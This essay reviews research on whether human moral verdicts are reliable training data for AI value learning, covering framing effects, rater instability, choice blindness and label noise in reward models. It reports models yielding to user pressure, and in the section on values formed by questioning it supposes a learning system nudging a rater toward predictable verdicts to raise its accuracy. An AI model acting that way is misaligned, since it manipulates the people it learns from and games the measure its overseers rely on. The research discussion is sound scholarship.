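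Sinnott-Armstrong's side can use the same 20 points, because a gap between groups shows only the minimum share of people whose verdict depends on the wording. Suppose 60% approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another. This could happen if a fifth of people switched from approval to disapproval and everyone else held steady. It could also happen if all of the 60% switched to disapproval and all of the other 40% switched to approval, so that nobody gave the same verdict under both wordings. McDonald and colleagues object to Demaree-Cotton's inference partly because it hides such differences between people. Finding out who switches requires giving both wordings to the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some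 moral judgments.

A verdict that survives one change of wording may still change under another. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing it, only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of verdicts would survive all three. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and replies that nobody had tested how such influences combine. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change how strongly people hold a verdict without reversing it. The paper presents this as a problem for philosophers, but it would also affect any dataset of ratings on a scale.

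Philosophers ask whether a person can trust an intuition, but an engineer who labels cases by majority vote needs to know whether the majority would change. A shift of 20 points can reverse the majority when people are divided, but is unlikely to when most of them agree. In another study that Demaree-Cotton cites, 56% of people who had just read the footbridge case said it was not permissible to divert a trolley onto a looping track, compared with 34% of those who had just read the switch case. The majority label therefore depended on which case people had read first.

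Demaree-Cotton's estimate of the effect is close to the meta-analysis's. If approval would otherwise split evenly, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations between two wordings means about 40% approval under one and 60% under the other, which matches her estimate of 20 points. The corrected figure of 0.22 means about 46% and 54%. Even with this smaller difference, the majority verdict of 1,001 raters would go in the direction the wording favors about 99% of the time.

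Framing affects verdicts less in clear-cut cases. Demaree-Cotton expects people to resist framing when they hold strong opinions, and she notes that the order of questions hardly changes verdicts on the footbridge case. Joshua May, a rationalist, argues that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) criticize his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argue that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were right.

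An engineer does have one advantage over a person wondering whether to trust her own intuition, because the engineer knows which wording the rater saw. If 60% again approve under the favourable wording and 40% under the other, and nobody approves only under the less favourable one, then anyone who disapproves under the favourable wording would have disapproved under either. Someone who approves under it has a one in three chance of having done so because of the wording. Answers that go against the wording are therefore better evidence.

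### Do experts resist?

The order in which cases are presented can change the verdicts of professional philosophers, even though they know these cases and have practised spotting irrelevant differences. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers, other academics and members of the public in 2012, and Demaree-Cotton reports the results for a dilemma involving a life vest. Among people with a PhD in ethics, 38% judged a harmful act and a harmful omission to be morally equivalent if they had read about the act first, compared with 17% if they had read about the omission first. This 21-point gap was larger than the 11-point gap among people outside universities.

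The order of the cases even affected the philosophers' general principles. After judging a series of cases, participants said whether killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% said it was worse if they had judged the side-effect cases first, compared with 46% if they had judged the cases of killing as a means first. Among the public, the difference was only seven points, in the opposite direction. One explanation is that philosophers are unusually good at post hoc reasoning and adjusted their principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

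In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to order effects or to a version of the disease wording. Self-reported expertise on the issues didn't help, and neither did a forced delay during which participants were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case. Hiring ethicists as raters, or paying raters to pause, therefore isn't a dependable way to prevent these effects.

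### When the only answers are A and B

The answers on offer can distort a verdict as much as the description of the case can. The Moral Machine, whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, showed visitors two possible outcomes of a car crash and made them pick one. The researchers used these choices to estimate nine preferences, listed in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, including preferences for sparing the young over the old, women over men, fit people over unfit people and high-status people over low-status people.

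Suppose 100 visitors each choose whether to save a fit person or an unfit one. Twenty think fitness should count, and they choose the fit person. The other 80 think it shouldn't, but they have to choose someone, and 48 of them choose the fit person. The total is 68 to 32, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the fit person a score 2.1 times as high as the unfit person's. An algorithm that follows the higher score will save the fit person every time, even though 80 of the 100 visitors think fitness shouldn't count.

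Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray criticized this forced choice in 2020. They also offered people the option of having the car treat the potential victims equally, and many preferred it. Defenders of the forced choice can say that a car sometimes can't save everyone, so it is useful to know whom people would save. But the car could instead follow a rule that ignores physical fitness, such as braking in its own lane, and people can reasonably want such a rule even if it sometimes kills the person they would have chosen to save.

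Researchers have also used the forced-choice results as a benchmark for AI models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with the human preferences from the original experiment. By this standard, a model that gave no weight to social status would count as departing from human preferences, even if most people would want it to give none.

Dickerson and colleagues added a third answer, such as tossing a coin, to kidney allocation questions to let respondents express indecision. Language models seldom used it, whereas people often express indecision about such cases. With only two options, a question can't distinguish a community split between two firm opinions from one whose members are all torn. A coin toss is still ambiguous, since one rater may choose it because she thinks everyone deserves an equal chance, and another because he doesn't want to feel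 responsible for a death.

### The repairman, the robot and the engineers

Most of the verdicts in ETHICS and Delphi concern what people do. A developer who uses them to train an AI system assumes that the same standards apply to machines and to the people who build them. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this assumption with 1,002 US adults. In their scenario, a runaway mine train is about to kill four miners, and someone at the scene can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Each participant read one of four versions of the scenario and answered two questions.

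| Whose conduct participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the plain robot about equally, but approval fell when the story mentioned engineers. The clearest difference was between the share of people who thought the plain robot should divert the train and the share who thought the engineers should program it to do so, which was 13 percentage points lower. The gap between the engineers and the repairman was about eight points on each question, which is borderline statistically significant. The experiment therefore only suggests that people hold programmers to stricter standards than they hold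 a man at the lever.

The drop for the programmed robot looks like a framing effect, since anyone who thinks about it knows that somebody programmed the plain robot too. The question about the engineers, however, concerns a different act. Chen and Xie suggest that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, or that people object to giving a machine such decisions at all. Either concern could be a value that people would keep on reflection. If so, a machine that learned only from verdicts on repairmen would not learn it.

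In the same experiment, 89 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should happen anyway, while 43 said that it was permissible but shouldn't happen. So for about 13% of participants, the label in a dataset would depend on whether the developer asked what is permissible or what should happen. Chen and Xie suggest that the first group may have both a stored prohibition on harming the one miner and a calculation in favour of saving the four, with neither cancelling the other, which would fit Cushman's theory. It is also possible that some participants read "impermissible" as "against the company's rules".

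### Five mice and a button

All these people were judging stories, and they might have chosen differently with a real lever in front of them. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this with mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. They believed that the five were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Other participants, who only imagined the situation, were about twice as likely not to press the button.

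Participants had also answered a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas. Their answers didn't predict whether they pressed the real button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected in 2019 that the study overlooked other evidence linking hypothetical judgments to behaviour. They added that trolley dilemmas are most useful for separating the mental processes behind a judgment, which doesn't depend on predicting behaviour. The comparison is also uneven, because the standard dilemmas involve human deaths and the real one involved pain to mice. Different people faced the real and hypothetical versions of the mouse dilemma, so the study can't show whether a person's hypothetical answer would have predicted their real choice.

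Even in a perfect version of this experiment, a woman who says she wouldn't press the button and then presses it gives a value learner two conflicting pieces of evidence. When she imagines the decision, she has time to think and loses nothing by getting it wrong. When she makes it in the laboratory, she is under pressure and her choice has real consequences. Treating the action as the true expression of her values is another normative assumption.

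### "No" to both questions

Language models learn from human text and human ratings, so they could pick up people's framing effects or acquire new ones. 404 Media gives an example in which someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. Models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether the person should stay on the call instead of helping.

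*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. Nine of these set self-interest against the common good, and the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. In the other 13, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models more often endorsed doing nothing, showing a stronger form of the omission bias that people also have.

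A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording to separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards answering "no". Most models showed both biases. Their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way, whereas people had no general bias towards "no". A third study found the same pattern in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with 491 people for comparison.

The fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version trained only to predict text didn't show the two biases, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, but the evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't isolate which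 part of that training was responsible.

It is also mildly good news for training on human verdicts, because learning from people's choices in experiments did not produce the biases. Rating a chatbot's answers is a different task, since a rater may prefer a cautious reply about someone else's dilemma even if she would act boldly in it herself. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how good a model's answers are isn't enough to detect such problems. A single answer of "no" can look sensible to a rater who never sees the opposite question.

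### Copied biases and new ones

The models' omission bias exaggerates a human tendency, but people don't seem to share their preference for "no". In surveys, people tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, now a generation or more old, for the same tendency and found that they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, changing the answer options from a neutral A/B to yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

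Models can also copy human biases more directly. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That shows only that people like having more money, but the models behaved as if people favoured Tenits, and favoured Tenits themselves. In another experiment, the models read scientific reports that described loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, as a bias. The stronger the bias in the report, the stronger it was in the models' own choices. These were economic choices, so moral verdicts might work differently, but value learning has to avoid the kind of mistake the models made in the first experiment, where they inferred a preference from behaviour that didn't reveal one.

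Separating an omission bias from a bias towards "no" takes careful design. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver says so, and in the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that decides based on what happens to the deer should give opposite answers to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?" A model that answers "no" to both prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer.

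The models chose inaction in both versions in between 6% and 55% of pairs. Within each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. For example, the rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 49% to 11%. These rates overstate how common the problem is in general, because the researchers had selected cases on which simulated philosophers disagreed. "No" also means inaction in both versions, so a model that merely favours the word "no" would get the same score. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made the reverse error in 23% of pairs by choosing to intervene both times.

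Having models state a moral principle before answering reduced the double "no" on average, while having them answer first and then argue against their own answer increased it. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that answers early in favour of inaction then rationalizes that answer, much as Haidt says people do.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just changing the answer labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about those choices don't hold up.

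Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran the most thorough test so far, with 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models. In an ordinary yes/no question, the approving answer is "yes" and is usually listed first. Huang separated the effects of verdict, word and position by asking about both approval and opposition, reversing the order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Some models looked unbiased only because two biases cancelled out. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, favoured the word "no" but also favoured whichever answer came first. Several of the newest models had a hidden bias towards one kind of verdict that remained even with neutral labels.

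With the most reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring answers because of their position, but the answer word still swayed it. Like people, models were most affected by the format on dilemmas where they were nearly undecided, and the effect disappeared where they had a firm view.

Huang then let the models describe in their own words what they would do and had other models classify the replies. About 97.5% of the replies gave a clear course of action, and the two model families used as classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The results also matched a separate set of graded ratings well. Free answers therefore seem to remove much of the distortion from the answer format. They don't remove the influence of the story's description of the case, which Huang kept fixed throughout.

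## Do people give the same verdict twice, and is there a value behind it?

People may answer the same question differently on different days, even when it is worded fairly. Suppose Tess condemns the push on Monday and approves of it on Friday, after reading the same words both times. If a developer asks her only on Monday, the dataset will record "wrong" with no sign that her answer might change. Most datasets of moral verdicts contain only one answer per person for each case.

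### Ten sessions with the same patients

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people repeatedly chose between two kidney patients, with 60 pairs per session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The second study was larger, but only 52 of its 82 recruits answered enough questions to be included.

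On three easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided the participants, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports an elderly relative and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, supports no elderly relative and has waited three. The two also differ in weight and in how much they could work after a transplant.

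People changed their answers most when the weights estimated from their own choices gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Mistaken clicks don't explain the changes, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't explain them either. On the pair above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. The number of features that differed didn't matter much, since one of the easy pairs also differed on all five.

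Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This small gap slightly understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions and so contained less random error. A better benchmark for the 80% is an imaginary participant who follows one fixed rule. Models of that participant's sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, so about half of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting a model to so few choices.

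### Two measures of stability

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more people. They invited participants to five sessions of 60 comparisons and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each patient had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

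Their first measure, response stability, is the number of times a person gave her more common answer to a repeated comparison, divided by the number of times she saw it. Suppose three people see the same pair six times:

| Participant | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | A, A | A, A | A, A | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Ivan | A, B | A, A | B, A | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
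| Judy | A, A | A, A | B, B | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

Ivan appears to waver, while Judy appears to have changed her mind, but they get the same score.

The second measure, model stability, looks at the whole pattern of someone's choices. The researchers fitted a model to each person's 60 answers in a session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs. They corrected for lucky agreement with the formula

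$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If Judy's first and third models agree on 80% of pairs, and chance alone would give 50%, her model stability is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. A score of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 means that they do no better than chance.

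On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Two answers from the same person will conflict more often than that. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 15% of the time, two of her answers to the same comparison will differ about 26% of the time. The rates of departure could also be higher among the people who dropped out.

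Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure, which put 147 people in the more stable half on both and 153 in the less stable half on both. AI models predicted the less stable group's choices less accurately. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for that group. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse for all groups. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of Ivan's values couldn't predict the days on which he departs from them.

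### Wavering or changing one's mind

If Ivan's changes are noise, averaging his six answers gives a better estimate of his view than any one of them. If Judy thought about the case between sessions and now sees it differently, averaging gives patient A, the choice she has rejected, so an engineer should use her latest answers instead. Keswani and colleagues call changes like Judy's "legitimate" and want AI systems to follow them but ignore changes caused by tiredness or distraction.

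They argue that the changes in their data aren't just random noise, because people changed more often on comparisons that were hard for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer. The evidence about hard comparisons is weaker than it looks, because random noise around fixed values would also produce more changes on close calls. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person with completely fixed values picks the patient she scores higher with probability $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the scores. With a gap of 3, she picks that patient 95% of the time and gives different answers on two occasions about 9% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, she picks that patient 62% of the time and gives different answers about 47% of the time.

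The change in prediction accuracy over time is a better clue. If Ivan's values are fixed and his noise is constant, a model trained on his first session should predict his second and fifth sessions equally well. For people who were unstable on both measures, the model's errors grew as they answered more questions after the training session. The trend was clear in three of the four tests and borderline in the fourth. The way these people chose was probably changing, although they might also have become more careless.

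The stable participants also changed over the sessions, relying on fewer features and giving more weight to the one that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have got tired and started ignoring most of the information, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have been working out what they thought, which would make the later answers better. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't settle which explanation is right for a given person, because they don't show why that person changed.

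Boerstler and colleagues cite a study of why people reverse their verdicts on dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, reversed their verdict when they saw the dilemma again about a week later. Participants then judged the dilemmas a third time. If they had changed their minds for good reasons, most of the changes should have lasted, but people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to reverse it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

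This suggests that most of the changes were not moral learning. It isn't conclusive, because people are poor at reporting the causes of their judgments, and someone thinking hard about a dilemma may go back and forth for weeks. The strangeness of the dilemmas probably didn't cause the changes, since Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that verdicts on them were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

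### Answers from people with no opinion

Ivan's answers might vary because he has no view about these patients. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this possibility in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that many of them had answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations they have in mind at the time. For example, people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher rating.

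Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots with reward models. They sort raters' answers into four types. The examples below are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot reply on different occasions.

| Type of answer | Where it comes from | Main warning sign | Example |
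|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion | The answer changes when the same question returns | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot | The answer changes with an equivalent wording | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater is confused or not paying attention | The answer changes with the order of the options, or makes no sense | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
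| Genuine preference | The rater has a real opinion, though it may not be settled | None, or only moderate changes on a question of values | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

Another test is whether someone takes a consistent position across different questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences cautiously, fix the task when it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

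The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected inconsistent cases, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The tests also didn't determine the classification. The scores for "Hello" and for the Kanye West reply both changed when people were asked the same question again. The researchers put the two in different categories because they could imagine reasons for scoring the Kanye West reply high or low, but not for "Hello". They acknowledge that other people might classify some cases differently.

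In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. If inconsistency were only random error, removing those raters should not have shifted the average in one direction.

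The result doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 will rarely contradict herself by 15 points, whether or not she has thought about any of them. Removing inconsistent raters might therefore keep strict people as well as people with real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

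### Unstable raters and raters who disagree

Suppose a chatbot replies to a grieving user with a warm message that contains little information, and developers ask raters how helpful it is. Ivan rates it 80 on Monday and 40 on Friday. Hana rates it 80 both times, and Karl rates it 40 both times. Ivan's ratings average 60, as do Hana's and Karl's combined, but Ivan's ratings are unstable, while Hana and Karl consistently disagree with each other.

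Hana and Karl may be interpreting "helpful" differently rather than disagreeing about values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If Hana was rating comfort and Karl was rating information, they might give identical scores once someone told them which to rate. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, because each applies their own interpretation consistently. A developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean.

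The kidney studies show how repeated questions can tell instability from disagreement. Patient A was chosen in 53% of all answers to the hard pair described above, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had answered at random, that second figure would have been about 60%, rather than 50%, because the measure counts whichever answer each person gave more often. Most of the split therefore came from people who held fairly steady but different views.

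Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, recorded the full spread of verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used. ETHICS had kept only stories with nearly unanimous verdicts. Language models matched the human spread well when people agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of approving answers from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, often because the models settled on one verdict. Nobody asked the Reddit users again a week later, so the data can't show how many would have changed their verdict.

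### Defending an answer nobody gave

A person who gives the same verdict twice may simply remember what she said. Choice blindness experiments test more directly how firmly she holds a verdict, by secretly swapping her recorded choice for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarizes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

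In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried this with moral attitudes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people read general principles, and others read statements about current issues in Sweden, such as whether it is wrong to hide immigrants who face deportation. When participants turned back to the first page, a patch of glue had pulled off a slip of paper and revealed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that hiding immigrants was deplorable now appeared to have strongly agreed that it was commendable. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

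Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting the ones they said only afterwards had felt wrong. About 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They noticed reversals of stronger answers more often, but still missed 31% of reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

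These results could support Haidt's view that people invent reasons after reaching a verdict. But Hall and colleagues argue that they also pose a difficulty for that view, because if a gut feeling had produced the original answer, the reversed answer should have felt wrong, and often it didn't.

Missing a swap doesn't prove that someone had no attitude. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of Swedes have no views on the most prominent moral issues in their news. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests another explanation. To someone who sees an answer on her own form, it seems more likely that she holds that view than that she made a serious mistake on a simple questionnaire. In that paper's two experiments, participants corrected 12% of swapped political answers when the experimenter used a magic trick, but 41% with a less magical procedure, where a malfunction may have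 seemed more plausible. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in the kind of task used to train chatbots. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. The raters did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

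The written justifications suggest that many of these raters had formed a preference and remembered something about it. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the response the rater had originally chosen, though she didn't mention a swap. In 21% it matched the one swapped in, and in most of the rest it was too vague to tell. Language models classified the explanations, with some human checks.

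Most of Wu's comparisons weren't moral questions, and few people care much which of two chatbot answers about Venus is better. The 91% also isn't a rate of wrong labels, because ordinary rating projects record the rater's first choice and don't swap anything. But raters may not catch recording errors, even if a developer shows them their answers again. Wu describes one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that affected the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found it months after release by inspecting the data by hand.

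Replacing human raters with language models brings other problems. Wu tested fifteen models, and most detected when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, as long as their earlier reasoning was still visible. With that reasoning removed, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the wrong attribution 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When a user pressed the models to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed it in about 91% of cases.

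### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also deliberately flipped some of the labels in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The usual way to check a reward model is to measure how often it ranks a pair of responses in the same order as people did. For the smaller of the two models tested, this accuracy barely moved until the damage was severe:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unflipped labels |
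|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

When a tenth of the labels were flipped, the model's answers changed on one pair in nine, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The drop was small because some changes made right answers wrong and others corrected wrong answers.

The Bradley-Terry model also helps explain why accuracy holds up. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B. The best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the share favouring A becomes

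$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

and the gap shrinks to $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$. Response A still comes out ahead, so a test that looks only at the order finds nothing wrong, although the gap has fallen by almost half. In Wu's experiments the average gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

Random mistakes leave the order intact as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped and there is enough data, but the shrinking gap matters once the model has to choose between responses. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 chatbot responses and used the model trained on unflipped labels to score the picks. As more labels were flipped, the picks got worse, and at 50% they were no better than random. The models trained on flipped labels still gave their own picks higher scores when they had more responses to choose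 from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People contradict themselves most on close calls, but Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is much worse than wavering. If Ivan is torn between two responses and tosses a coin, he will still pick the one he usually prefers about half the time. Raters would do as much damage as Wu did only if nearly all of them chose wrongly on nearly all close calls, which a shared systematic error might cause.

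### When the question creates the value

Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that in many areas people have no preference until someone asks, so asking partly forms the values an AI system is supposed to learn. If so, unstable answers may reflect the lack of an existing value rather than measurement error. People's choices also seem able to change what they want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes research in which people came to like a rejected option more after being led to believe they had chosen it. Wu cites a study in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions.

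This is partly right. Most people have never considered whether a kidney should go to someone who has waited longer or to someone who would live longer. Hana may have no view until she takes a survey about it, work one out over several sessions, and hold it for the rest of her life. Her value would still be real even though it started in a survey, just as the student who argued herself out of eating meat really does care about animals.

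But if answering a question were enough to create a value, whoever wrote the question would have a lot of control over what people value. Hall and colleagues suspect that some participants might have kept their reversed opinions if nobody had told them about the trick. A man who now thinks hiding immigrants is commendable only because a slip of paper came unstuck has a new attitude. Whether it is a value depends on whether he would keep it after learning about the slip. He might keep it if the arguments he invented while defending it now convince him.

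A learner should therefore aim at what a person would stand by if she knew how she had come to think it, rather than automatically using her first answer, her latest answer or the average. She may not have a settled value yet, and the learner has to allow for that. If Ivan is repeatedly asked to choose between two patients and picks each half the time, his answers fit a lottery at least as well as a rule that always favours patient A, though someone would have to ask him whether he would accept a lottery. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients care about the choice even if the person making it is indifferent.

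The problem becomes harder when the system that learns from people also talks to them. It could raise its measured accuracy at predicting Hana's verdicts either by learning what she cares about or by nudging her towards verdicts that are easier to predict. To tell these apart, a developer would need to know what Hana thought before the system started asking, and whether she accepts the way it changed her mind.

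## Which judgments, and which reasons, make better training data

A developer who asks Hana whether she accepts what changed her mind already does more than record her verdicts. Researchers have proposed several ways to go further. A developer could keep only the verdicts that people give under good conditions, have people think for longer before they answer, collect reasons as well as verdicts, or give the machine a target other than verdicts. These proposals answer different parts of the sceptical argument, whose premises were that verdicts are good data only so far as they depend on what people value, that they also depend heavily on other things, and that a learner can't tell the two apart.

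### Keeping only considered judgments

A developer can challenge the second premise by filtering the training data. If haste, fear and self-interest distort many verdicts, the developer can discard the verdicts people gave under those influences and train on the rest.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls, whose early work inspired Delphi's builders, set aside verdicts that people give hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the remaining verdicts "considered judgments" and wanted people to look for principles that fit them, revising either the principles or the judgments when the two clash.

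Suppose a rater named Maya is sure that a heavy drinker should wait longer for a kidney than someone who never drank. Her principle is that people who damaged their own health should wait longer. But she is just as sure that a nurse who ruined her kidneys by taking painkillers for years so she could keep working shouldn't wait longer. Maya could narrow her principle to people who were reckless, or she could decide that she was too hard on the drinker. If she keeps adjusting until her principles and verdicts agree, she reaches what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that, for the foreseeable future, this method is available only locally, so Maya might use it to settle her views on transplants but not her whole morality.

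Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose a related procedure for aligning AI with a limited set of moral intuitions, meaning moral judgments that people make automatically and hold with confidence. Psychologists would collect these intuitions in controlled experiments and try to reduce bias as people judge. For example, they might warn people that framing matters, ask them to consider the opposite answer, or show them pictures of admired African Americans to weaken racial prejudice. Researchers would then work out reasons that could justify the intuitions and debate them.

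Some conflicts would remain after all this. One person may think companies should be free to use customers' data unless the customers opt out, while another thinks companies should have to ask first. If both views are unbiased and supported by good reasons, Cecchini and colleagues would leave the choice to politics.

The evidence for their filters is uneven. They cite research in which confident moral judgments were more stable than weak ones, which gives some support to selecting for confidence. But the warning they cite as reducing framing effects comes from a study of climate change, and a similar prompt did not reduce these effects when philosophers judged moral dilemmas.

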